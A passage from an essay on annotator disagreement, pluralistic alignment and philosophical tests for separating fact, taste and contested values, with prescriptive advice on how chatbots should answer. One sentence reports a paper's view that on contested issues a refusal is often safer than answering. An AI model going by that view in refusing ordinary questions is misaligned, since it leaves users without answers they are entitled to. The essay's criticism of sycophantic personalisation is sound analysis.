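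Basile and colleagues place questions on a spectrum according to how much people agree, instead of dividing them into subjective and objective ones. They point out that agreement can be low even in medicine. Pathologists grading ovarian tumours reached a kappa of only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a good reason not to rely on one pathologist, but we can't tell from the level of agreement whether a question has a correct answer, because a tumour has the same features however many pathologists recognise them.

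### Predicting who will object

A model trained on everyone's labels should be able to predict who would object to a new comment. Since 2021 researchers have tested this in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements. The 2023 edition covered offensiveness, hate speech and misogyny. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams predicted either the spread of labels for each item or each annotator's label.

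The table shows the errors in predicting individual annotators' labels. The rows use different measures, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Question | Annotators | Best team's error | Error from always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this reply ironic? | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| How sarcastic is this reply? | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Do these two questions mean the same? | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
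| Does this statement follow from the text? | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The irony task is the closest to judging whether a comment is offensive, since many annotators gave yes-or-no answers, and its results were disappointing. The best system was wrong about 29% of the time, against 32% for a method that ignored the annotators, and no other team did significantly better than that method. The big improvements came where there were only four annotators, who had also explained their labels. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether a system could predict the reaction of someone new.

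The overall winner gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The examples helped a great deal, while details such as age and gender added almost nothing. Another team, however, found nationality and ethnicity useful. To predict whether Anna will object to a joke, it seems safer to look at the jokes she has objected to before than to guess from her religion.

Models also have the most trouble predicting people with unusual opinions. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. Prediction error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with the others, where an error of 1 means that every prediction missed by the full width of the rating scale. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference. This is awkward for perspectivists,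 who keep all the labels partly to represent people in the minority.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that developers who want better performance should write guidelines that help annotators agree. That makes sense for labelling tumours, but with offensive jokes, the scores might improve only because the guidelines no longer let Anna label a joke offensive when it offends her.

### Carelessness or a different view?

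Some disagreement is just error. Annotators get tired, misread instructions or click the wrong button, and some choose whatever labels earn them the most money. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks.

Suppose, as a rough model, that each annotator randomly gives the opposite of their real view with probability e. Someone who labels the same comment twice will contradict themselves with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 25% if e is about 0.15. At that rate, if all ten annotators really thought the joke was harmless, three or more would still call it offensive about one time in six. Real inconsistency is probably less random, because people waver most over borderline comments. Still, a soft label of 0.3 from ten people is weak evidence that anybody was offended.

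The oldest remedy is a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody can observe, and estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. It gives less weight to annotators who often disagree with the others. This works well when annotators are counting the people in a photograph. But if Anna regularly objects to jokes that most annotators find harmless, the method will treat her as unreliable. As *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes, disagreement can indicate error where only one label can be correct. The developer has to know whether the task is of that kind before choosing the method.

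*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens 2025) relaxes the assumption by supposing that each comment has one correct label *for each group* of annotators, and that people give their own group's label unless they are being careless. The method can therefore keep a minority's view while discarding random clicks. In simulations, its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumed one correct label for everybody. However, each simulated group had a single true opinion, so the data matched the method's assumption.

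Members of real groups don't always agree. Tom belongs to the same minority as Anna and doesn't mind the joke, so NUTMEG would probably treat his label as careless. When Ivey and colleagues trained models on real labels, their method improved predictions about politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suspect that views of what is offensive didn't vary systematically between the groups. For instance, some annotators may have objected to any vulgar language, even in an encouraging remark.

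Another approach is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether a statement was true, false or undecided given a short text, and explain each label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still thought their own explanation made sense.

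Annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5 against a text saying that a newspaper's price for them might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator marked the statement false because "5 or 6 cents" isn't $5, but later rejected that reasoning, presumably on noticing that the text gave only the lowest price. Across 500 items, 129 of the 878 different labels (15%) turned out to be errors. Removing explanations that their own writers rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect, and keeping only those that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Even then, items had an average of 1.28 labels each, so some of the disagreement wasn't carelessness.

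This is the most convincing of the methods, because it catches slips and doesn't depend on the majority being right. But it can't catch a mistake that somebody sincerely believes, since a flat-Earther, for example, would stand by his explanation a month later.

The same problem affects *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which separates disagreement caused by difficult items from disagreement caused by annotators' lasting habits. It concludes that a single shared truth becomes "less defensible" when certain pairs of annotators consistently agree or clash. Annotators who follow a stable pattern aren't choosing labels at random, but they may still be wrong, just as flat-Earthers are wrong despite consistently agreeing with one another.

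Sometimes the labels are too sparse to interpret. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. That person may have had a strict idea of what counts as an emotion or skipped most of the work.

### Perspectivism in philosophy

Philosophers use "perspectivism" for an older idea, that knowledge or judgement is always from a vantage point. Friedrich Nietzsche wrote in 1887 that we can know things only from some perspective, and that the more eyes we bring to a thing, the more completely we understand it. The philosopher of science Ronald Giere applied a similar idea to scientific instruments. *Moderate Physical Perspectivalism* (2024) explains his point that an instrument responds only to certain kinds of input, so its readings depend on its design as well as on what it measures. Michela Massimi, who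 defends a related view, holds that the facts themselves don't depend on anyone's perspective, although scientists' claims to know them do.

Suppose Tom hurts his hand, and a doctor takes an X-ray and a thermal image. The X-ray shows a broken bone but not the inflammation, and the thermal image shows the inflammation but not the break. Both images are accurate but partial, and they don't contradict each other, because a hand can be both broken and inflamed.

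The two pictures of the hand show how perspectivism differs from relativism. Both are accurate by everybody's standard and they involve no disagreement, so partial views of this kind don't meet Kölbel's first condition for faultless disagreement, that one person believes what the other denies. An assessment relativist, by contrast, thinks that Anna and Tom contradict each other about liquorice, and that each claim is true by one person's standard.

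The boundary is harder to maintain in physics, where scientists may have no neutral way to describe what they have perspectives on. *Perspectives in and on Quantum Theory* (2026) illustrates the problem with people describing an elephant. If we can say that they are all describing an elephant, we seem to return to ordinary realism, but if we can't, perspectivism may be "simply relativism by another name". A perspectivist like Massimi can accept the first option without much loss, because we still need several people to describe the one elephant.

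### Which kind does labelling assume?

Basile and colleagues hope that differing labels can show "complementarity" instead of confusion, which sounds like the views of Giere and Massimi. Annotators' observations can complement each other. For example, Anna may notice that a joke repeats an old insult, while Tom notices that the speaker is mocking people who use it, and both can be right.

Unlike the two pictures of Tom's hand, the labels "offensive" and "not offensive" contradict each other. A form with two boxes records Anna and Tom's verdicts but not what they noticed. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) makes the broader criticism that a model can offer several answers while its categories go unexamined. A filter trained on two boxes has no label for "fine between friends, but insulting from a stranger". Asking annotators for explanations, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did,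 comes closer to perspectivism in the philosophical sense.

The methods for processing labels make different assumptions about truth. Dawid and Skene's method is absolutist, since it estimates one true label for each comment. NUTMEG's is closer to contextualism, because the annotator's group determines which label is correct, no matter who reads it later. A soft label needs no theory of truth, because it only records, for example, that three people in ten called the comment offensive, which even an absolutist can accept. And a developer who keeps every label might just want to find out later who was right. So perspectivism in machine learning doesn't commit anyone to relativism, though researchers who speak of a correct label for each group have moved towards it.

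Whether the joke is offensive also depends on what somebody means by the question. They may want to know whether it offends people, which is a matter of fact that the labels give evidence about, or whether people are *right* to be offended. The second question depends partly on moral judgements, which can't be settled by counting annotators. When Anna asks a model whether she can use a joke in a speech, it can tell her who would probably mind and why, point out a slur if there is one, and leave the decision to her.

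A website has to decide whether to hide the comment. Xu and colleagues suggest learning from courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish the dissenting judges' opinions. A moderator could likewise leave the joke up and record why three annotators objected, which would help if someone appealed.

### Three ways for a chatbot to be pluralistic

A chatbot also has to deal with disagreement when it answers questions. Pluralistic alignment means designing models to reflect the variety of people's values instead of an average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms. The table applies them to the joke and to the shape of the Earth, on the assumption that 10% of the population thinks the Earth is flat.

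| Form | What the model does | "Is this joke offensive?" | "Is the Earth flat?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents all the reasonable answers | Explains why some people object and others don't | May include "yes" as a reasonable view |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a stated standpoint | Answers as Anna would, or as Tom would | Says yes if asked to answer as a flat-Earther |
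| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a population would | Says yes three times in ten | Says yes one time in ten |

The first form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues intend it for questions with no established correct answer. They call an answer correct if somebody can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people, across various backgrounds, would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if there is some inconclusive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

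Both definitions accept popularity in place of evidence. If a large part of the public thinks that Trump won the 2020 election, that answer counts as reasonable even though officials have verified that Biden won. A developer could avoid this by letting popularity count only where evidence can't settle the question. Sorensen and colleagues allow further restrictions on what counts as reasonable. They also see the risk of false balance, and suggest that the model state how much support each answer has. Koehler's experiments suggest this would help little, since his readers misjudged the experts' agreement even when given an exact count.

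Steerable pluralism requires only that an answer fit the chosen standpoint. This can be very useful, for example when Anna asks what a utilitarian would say about eating chicken. Some answers would plainly be wrong *as* utilitarian answers. But the answer that fits a flat-Earther's standpoint is that the Earth is flat. This does no harm if Tom asked for a speech by a character in a play, or if the model makes clear that it is describing what flat-Earthers believe. The danger is greater when the model picks the standpoint itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, so a model that had inferred Tom's beliefs from earlier chats might confirm them without his asking it to. As with reflective neutrality, a model may reasonably tailor values to the user, but not facts.

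Distributional pluralism makes no assumption about correct answers, because the model succeeds if it matches the population, right or wrong. That is what a researcher needs to simulate a survey, but it is a strange way to answer people. The model would tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat, without revealing that it tells most people the opposite. It works badly even for the joke, because seven users in ten would hear that the joke isn't offensive, three would hear that it is, and none would learn that people disagree. A model can avoid this by *reporting* the distribution, for example by saying "Most people wouldn't mind this, but quite a few would."

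Sorensen and colleagues also compared several models' answers to international survey questions before and after alignment training, and found that the training tends to make models less like the population. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 would be a perfect match. Every other model they tested on these questions also moved further away. That is a loss for someone who wants to study public opinion, but it would be an improvement on a factual question that much of the public gets wrong.

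*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a way to match people's preferences, but adds that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than mirroring the population. Equal approval is a different aim, since it depends on how people rate an answer and not on what they would have said themselves.

Sorensen and colleagues accept that there may be less need for pluralism where there is a single correct objective, as in a two-player game. Their three definitions don't identify those cases, so a developer has to identify them separately. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring a pluralistic model to speak up when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable views "or with available evidence". Under that rule, a model could explain to Tom why some people believe in a flat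 Earth, but it would also have to tell him that the evidence shows they are wrong.

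## How the eight cases compare, and which tests sort them

A developer who wants a model to offer several views on a joke, but only one on the shape of the Earth, needs a way to tell these questions apart. Philosophers, linguists and educational theorists have proposed several tests. Some are for whether a question has a correct answer for everyone, and others are for whether a teacher should treat it as open. The two kinds of test can give different results for the same question, because it can have a correct answer that nobody knows yet.

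### Whether people disagree

The simplest test is the behavioural criterion, which Charles Bailey proposed in 1971. It counts a question as controversial if a number of people in fact disagree about it, whatever the subject. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) illustrates the flaw in this test with a 2014 assignment that required eighth-graders in California to examine whether the Holocaust really happened or was propaganda for political and financial gain. Some people deny the Holocaust, so the question counts as controversial under Bailey's criterion.

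The philosopher of education Michael Hand adds that if teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, pupils will wrongly conclude that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief".

A defender could count only disagreements that involve a large share of the public. That would exclude Holocaust denial but not the 2020 election, and any cut-off would be arbitrary. Disagreement can still alert a developer to a question that needs a closer look.

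### Cognitive command

Wright's test is more demanding. He contrasts disputes of inclination, such as whether snails are delicious, with disputes of fact, such as whether the snails people eat in France also live in Scotland. If two photographs of the same scene are incompatible, one of the cameras must have been faulty or misused. If beliefs about a subject represent facts in a similar way, incompatible beliefs must also come from a fault or limitation in how people formed them.

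A subject exerts *cognitive command* if and only if we can know a priori, without investigating any particular dispute, that every difference of opinion about it will involve a cognitive shortcoming. Missing evidence, bad reasoning and poor eyesight all count as shortcomings. Wright (2001), in *On Being in a Quandary*, makes an exception for differences that arise because:

- the disputed claim is vague
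- the standards for accepting it are vague
- people require different amounts of evidence before they believe something.

The last exception can affect how we classify a claim. Wright counts "There are living organisms elsewhere in the solar system" as a matter of fact. But he suggests that "The belief that there is life elsewhere in the universe is justified" may be a matter of inclination, because some people believe things more readily than others.

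The main objection comes from the Simple Deduction, which concludes that every disagreement involves a mistake. If so, every subject exerts cognitive command, even taste. One reply is that a shortcoming has to be a flaw in how somebody reached a belief, not just a false belief. But Wright shows that a similar argument works even then. It assumes that people can find out whether something is tasty. This is plausible, since it would be odd for a food to be delicious in a way that nobody could ever detect.

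1. Suppose that Anna believes liquorice is tasty, Tom believes it isn't, and neither has a cognitive shortcoming.
2. Suppose also that liquorice is tasty.
3. Then it is possible to find out that it is.
4. So Tom is wrong about something he could have found out, which is a shortcoming and contradicts step 1.
5. So, given step 1, liquorice is not tasty.
6. Then it is possible to find that out, so Anna has a shortcoming, which also contradicts step 1.

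Even if we give up excluded middle, as Wright did in 2001, each person in the dispute must still regard the other as mistaken. Yet people who say "your opinion is as good as mine" mean it even while they disagree.

Wright now thinks that truth involves less in matters of taste than in astronomy. If Tom calls Anna's belief about liquorice false, he only records his disagreement. If he calls a belief about the Earth false, he implies that it misrepresents something. So a belief about liquorice can be false without being a failure, unlike a belief about the Earth, and step 4 doesn't follow.

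This reply saves the distinction but makes it harder to use as a test. To know whether calling a view on some subject "false" implies a failure, we already need to know whether the subject is a matter of taste. Cognitive command therefore describes well how disagreements about liquorice differ from disagreements about the shape of the Earth, but it is a poor test for questions that are hard to classify.

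### The "find" test

Linguists have a test that anybody can try. We put the disputed claim after "find" and see whether the sentence sounds natural. Kennedy and Willer (2016), in *Subjective attitudes and counterstance contingency*, compare these sentences about Lee, who studies oysters and eats no other animal:

- "Kim finds Lee fascinating" sounds natural.
- "Kim finds Lee vegetarian" sounds odd.
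- "Kim considers Lee vegetarian" sounds natural.
- "Kim considers the sum of two and two equal to four" sounds odd.

They explain the pattern by imagining conversations in which people agree on all the facts but make different decisions about how to use words. "Consider" is natural if the claim could be true in one of these conversations and false in another. "Find" is natural only if the claim's truth could still vary after people had settled everything they could by stipulation. People can say "For the purposes of this discussion, let's count Lee as vegetarian", but it would be strange to say "let's count Lee as fascinating".

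The two verbs therefore help separate disputes about taste from disputes about words. "I consider Pluto a planet" is natural, but "I find Pluto a planet" isn't. This fits the result of Chalmers's test.

"Consider" is a bad guide to whether there is a fact, though. Kennedy and Willer point out that "Kim considers Crimea part of Russia" sounds natural, while "Kim considers Burgundy part of France" sounds odd. The grammar is the same, but of the two regions, people dispute sovereignty only over Crimea. *The presumption of Realism* gives "Trump supporters consider the election stolen" as another natural example. The Crimea and election sentences sound natural because people disagree, so the "consider" test partly repeats the behavioural criterion.

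The "find" test is stricter, but it has a similar weakness. Silk, in *Evaluational Adjectives*, observes that "find" goes naturally with words for judging evidence, as well as words for taste, beauty and morals. Tom could say "I find it plausible that the Earth is flat" and still be wrong about the Earth. A defender can reply that we should test the disputed claim itself, not somebody's reaction to it, and "I find the Earth flat" does sound odd. That reply works here, but the test still shows only how people talk about a subject. Davies would add that the same word can be a matter of taste in one conversation and not in another, so no test of words alone can be enough.

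### What teachers should leave open

In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed the *epistemic criterion* as an alternative to Bailey's. Under it, a question is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without either view being "contrary to reason". By reason, Dearden meant the knowledge, standards and methods of checking that people have developed so far, so a question can stop being controversial as these develop. People could once reasonably disagree, for example, about what the far side of the Moon was like.

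Hand defended the criterion in 2008. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, sets out roughly what it requires of a teacher:

- If a claim is known to be true, teach it as true.
- If it is known to be false, try to correct pupils who believe it.
- If neither is known and the claim is a serious possibility, help pupils understand it without trying to make them believe or disbelieve it.

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy prefer a political criterion. They want schools to prepare pupils for debates that matter in public life, even if some positions in those debates are irrational. They have a point, since pupils will meet these positions when they vote. But a teacher can explain a debate without pretending that nobody knows the answer, for example by teaching both why Trump disputes the 2020 election and that he lost it.

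Bertucio, who is sympathetic to the epistemic criterion, objects to Dearden's definition of reason. If reason is whatever standards a society has developed, a society with poor moral reasoning can't get moral questions wrong. Teachers in the segregated American South might have concluded that racial supremacy was a reasonable view. Hand's defenders could answer that the criterion depends on the reasons available, not on the ones most people accept. Many people were making good arguments against segregation at the time.

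Another objection is that the criterion is hard to apply in a classroom. Hand says a teacher teaches a claim as true when they intend to persuade pupils of it. Tillson finds this unsatisfying, because two teachers could then behave identically and only one would be doing wrong. The problem is worse for AI models. Fisher and colleagues note that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent, and users see only a model's answers. Developers would do better to look at conduct, such as whether the model marks a pupil's answer wrong. Tillson thinks a teacher can mark "2 + 2 = 5" as wrong but not "blue is nicer than pink".

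Hand still defends the epistemic criterion. In *Revisited* (2026), he surveys the objections made to it since 2008 and argues that one of the main ones fails.

### The eight cases together

The table applies the tests to the eight questions. The entries for "find" depend on what sounds natural in English, and some readers may judge a few of them differently.

| Claim or question | Do people disagree? | Does it exert cognitive command? | Is it natural with "find"? | Is it open by the epistemic criterion? | Is it a live political debate? |
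|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquorice is tasty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joe might be in Boston | Yes | Yes, somebody lacks evidence | No | Yes, until somebody finds out | No |
| Pluto is a planet | Yes | Only once people agree on a definition | No, but "consider" is | Not under the IAU's definition, but which definition is best is open | Barely |
| Eating meat is wrong | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
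| The Earth is flat | Yes, a few people do | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who won the 2020 election? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The minimum wage should be raised | Yes | Yes for its effects, disputed for how to value them | Not for the number of jobs lost, but "I find $7.25 unfair" is | Yes, though some claims within it are settled | Yes |
| This comment is offensive | Yes | Partly | Yes | It depends on the comment | Sometimes |

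People disagree about all eight, so the behavioural criterion can't separate them. The political criterion groups the election with the ethics of eating meat, although only the election has a settled answer.

The liquorice and Joe cases are both open under the epistemic criterion, but for different reasons. Nobody in the conversation knows where Joe is, whereas Anna and Tom have both tasted the liquorice. Cognitive command separates the two cases. So a developer needs to ask both whether there is something to find out and whether anybody has found it out.

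### Why the tests clash over meat

"Karl finds it wrong to eat meat" sounds natural, so by the "find" test, the ethics of eating meat looks like a matter of taste. *The presumption of Realism* uses such sentences to argue that ordinary language doesn't favour moral realism, though many philosophers assume it does.

Translations provide more evidence. English speakers usually say "I think it's immoral", and "think" works for both facts and tastes. Swedish has a separate verb, *tycker*, which people don't use for plain matters of fact. In a collection of subtitles, Swedish translators chose *tycker* for 11 of 15 relevant sentences containing "think" and "immoral". French translators were less consistent. Of 40 such sentences, they used *trouver* ("find") in 14, *penser* ("think") in 12, and something else in 14.

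The numbers are small, and other evidence suggests that moral words differ from words for taste. In an English corpus study by McNally and Stojanovic, moral words occurred about three times as often with "consider" as with "find". *The presumption of Realism* also concedes that the way people speak can't show whether there are moral facts.

A bigger problem for a developer is that "find" doesn't separate eating meat from genocide. "Karl finds torture wrong" may sound odd, but *The presumption of Realism* explains that this is only because it is so obvious. If Karl were surrounded by people who condoned torture, the sentence would sound fine. The same is true of genocide, so a developer who relied on this test would have to put genocide in the same category as liquorice. The test also fails within the arts. Someone can say "I find *Three Blind Mice* better than Beethoven's Fifth", but Baker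 seems right that they would be mistaken.

Cognitive command doesn't resolve the moral case either. To apply it, we would have to know whether Anna or Tom must have missed something. A realist may say that one of them has failed to see how much a bird's pain matters, while an expressivist will say they just have different attitudes. So we would need to settle the dispute about moral truth before we could use the test.

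The epistemic criterion is more useful here because it separates eating meat from genocide and a developer can apply it without choosing a theory of moral truth.

Even if a moral question is closed, a model should give reasons as well as a verdict. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a response to Hand, accepts that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrination, but warns that the risk remains in many realistic situations. A model that says only "Genocide is wrong" is correct, but it would teach more by explaining why the usual excuses for genocide fail.

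### Why the tests clash over the comment

"Offensive" seems closer to "red" than to "tasty", although "I find this comment offensive" is as natural as "I find liquorice tasty". Wright notes that anyone who sees certain shades correctly and understands the word "red" must call them red. There is no flavour that everyone must call delicious in this way. But somebody who said that shouting a racial slur at a stranger wasn't offensive would either have missed something or not understand the word.

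Other comments are borderline. Anna and Tom may disagree about a mild joke because it isn't clear how bad a comment has to be to count as offensive. Wright's exception for vagueness covers this, so their disagreement wouldn't show that "offensive" lacks cognitive command, even if neither of them showed any shortcoming.

People's reactions can also depend on a mistake of fact. Wright recalls the comic magician Tommy Cooper, who slid down the stage curtain during a trick. Most of the audience laughed until they realised he was having a heart attack. An annotator who doesn't recognise a slur makes the same kind of mistake, but annotators who understand every word may still react differently. The entry in the table is "partly" because the same label can result from a missed fact, a borderline case or a difference in values.

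A developer therefore can't classify "Is this comment offensive?" once and apply the result to every comment. It would be better to ask annotators first whether a comment contains a slur or a threat, and then whether they object to it. Disagreement about the first question would usually mean somebody had made a mistake.

### Two opposite errors

A model treats fact as taste if it tells a flat-Earther that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, or calls the result of an election a matter of political opinion. This error harms the user if he acts on a false belief. It may also harm other people, such as passengers whose flights he schedules from a flat-Earth map. In politics, the error helps whichever side the evidence counts against.

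If a model describes Tom's dislike of liquorice as a mistake, it treats taste as fact, but this does little harm because he can ignore it. The error is more serious when people can't ignore the result. If a website's filter treats the majority's reaction to jokes as correct, members of a minority will keep seeing comments that most of them object to. If the filter treated Anna's reaction as correct for everyone, it would hide jokes that Tom and most other readers enjoy. The error harms people whose reactions differ from the standard, and they may not know that a different standard could have been chosen.

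The same thing can happen with contested values. If a developer believed its view on eating meat was as certain as the shape of the Earth, its model could press that view on millions of people. Those who disagreed would seem ignorant, when they might only have weighed things differently.

Neither error is always worse. Tillson would limit the epistemic criterion to *momentous* claims, where having a correct belief matters a great deal. He thinks it would be immoral to let pupils go on believing something false about those. A model should likewise try hardest not to treat fact as taste when somebody could lose their health or their vote. It should be most careful not to treat values as fact when it makes decisions for people who can't opt out.

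A model can also make both errors in one answer. Suppose it says that the number of jobs a $17 minimum wage would eliminate is "a matter of perspective", but that any decent person would support the increase. The question about jobs has a correct answer, and decent people disagree about whether to support the increase.

### What a fitting answer contains

| Kind of question | What the answer should contain | Example |
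|---|---|---|
| A settled fact | A plain statement | "Joe Biden won, with 306 electoral votes to 232." |
| A fact that isn't settled | A probability and the evidence for it | "About 50%. His car is in Berkeley, but his calendar says Boston." |
| How to use a word | A stated definition | "Not under the IAU's definition, because Pluto hasn't cleared its orbit." |
| Taste | An answer relative to a named standard | "You probably won't like it, since you dislike aniseed." |
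| Contested values | Several reasoned positions | "The main disagreement is over how much an animal's pain matters, and these are the best arguments on each side." |
| A mix of fact and value | The best estimates, then the values that lead to each conclusion | "The CBO expected 0.7 million fewer jobs and higher pay for most low-wage workers. Whether that is worth it depends partly on how you weigh a lost job." |
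| Offence | The relevant facts, then who is likely to object | "That word is an old slur, so many of your guests would probably mind." |

These are starting points, because the purpose of the conversation can change what somebody needs. If Tom asks for the case against eating meat, he doesn't need the case for it as well.

The wording matters too. Tillson compares "Jesus is the son of God" with "I believe that Jesus is the son of God". A teacher who says the first is asking pupils to accept it, while one who says the second is mostly reporting a belief. Hand doesn't object to teachers sharing their views on open questions in this way. A model could do the same when asked which of two paintings it prefers, although a view that reaches millions of people may have more influence than a teacher's.

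Softer wording such as "in my opinion" can mislead people about facts. *The presumption of Realism* notes that it is odd to say "In my opinion, Lionel Messi is 170 cm tall." But a historian can naturally say "In my opinion, King Arthur never existed", because experts use the phrase to give their judgement on a disputed matter of fact. The phrase can therefore mean either that the speaker is giving an expert judgement or that the matter is subjective. A model that is unsure of a fact should avoid it and say how likely it thinks the answer is to be correct.

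### Who decides which questions are open?

People also disagree about which questions belong in which row. Hess and McAvoy found that several of the American teachers they studied wanted to teach same-sex marriage as a closed question and regarded opposition to it as morally equivalent to racism. Opponents of same-sex marriage would see that as taking a side, and any developer that sorts questions faces the same complaint.

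Dearden recognised the problem, accepting that serious and mature people can disagree about whether something is known or still controversial. He wondered whether such disputes should be settled by whoever has the power to enforce an answer, by a vote or by experts, but didn't find a solution. He was somewhat reassured that people often agree a question is controversial even when they disagree about the answer.

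Experts can't always settle the matter. Sokal (2026), writing about which speakers universities should exclude, asks what it means for a once-controversial issue to be settled, and what to do if two academic disciplines reach different judgements. For example, physiologists and philosophers might disagree about whether fish feel pain, and about which of them is better qualified to say.

The philosopher David Archard objected to the epistemic criterion on similar grounds. He argued that sincere and careful people can disagree about whether a reason is good, and may never resolve their disagreement. Hand replied that careful people are not normally confused, and have reached agreement on important questions in most areas of life, including many about which moral reasons are good. Bertucio answered that public arguments about abortion, euthanasia and torture are full of disagreement about which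 moral reasons are good.

Bertucio draws on Alasdair MacIntyre, who imagined a future in which mobs have destroyed science and later generations try to rebuild it from scraps. They use the old scientific words but have lost the theories that gave those words meaning, so they can't settle their disputes. MacIntyre thought modern moral argument is in a similar state, because people argue from premises they have no shared way to compare. Bertucio concludes that when teachers declare a moral question closed, they are only announcing their own preferences, and that the majority or the loudest will get their way.

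One response would be to treat a question as closed only when every reasonable citizen accepts the same answer. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that this approach either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in avoiding them. If flat-Earthers count as reasonable, for example, schools can't teach that the Earth is round. If they don't count as reasonable, there must be a reason, and the obvious one is that the evidence is against them. In that case, the evidence decides whether the question is closed, rather than what reasonable citizens accept.

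The best reply is that the sorting isn't neutral, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. No alternative is neutral either. A model that treated every disputed question as open would take a side against everyone who thinks some are settled. Fisher and colleagues point out that even the idea of political neutrality gives priority to particular values, such as tolerance and civility.

Disagreement about whether a question is open also doesn't show that it is open. Someone who thinks it does is applying the behavioural criterion to the sorting itself. But people disagree about that criterion too, so by its own standard, whether to use it would be an open question. A developer has to rely on some standard, but this gives it no reason to abandon a good one, just as relativism gives nobody a reason to be neutral about meat. The developer can explain that it treats the 2020 election as settled because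 of the recounts, audits and court rulings, which anyone can check.

This reply works well for questions of fact, where Bertucio grants that the epistemic criterion is less troublesome. People can count electoral votes without resolving MacIntyre's worries about moral language. The reply works less well for a moral question that one side regards as closed. If Anna says that eating meat is as clearly wrong as slavery, and that people who ignore the suffering of animals aren't fair-minded, the developer has no neutral way to prove her wrong.

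A model can still be transparent about what it is doing. Bertucio suggests teaching pupils the history of moral ideas so that they notice the assumptions, including their own, behind current debates. A model could similarly tell Anna which assumptions separate her from Tom, and that it is treating the question as open because thoughtful people disagree about those assumptions. It shouldn't tell her that this judgement is neutral. The developer should also publish its reasons for treating questions as open or closed, so that people like Anna can challenge them.
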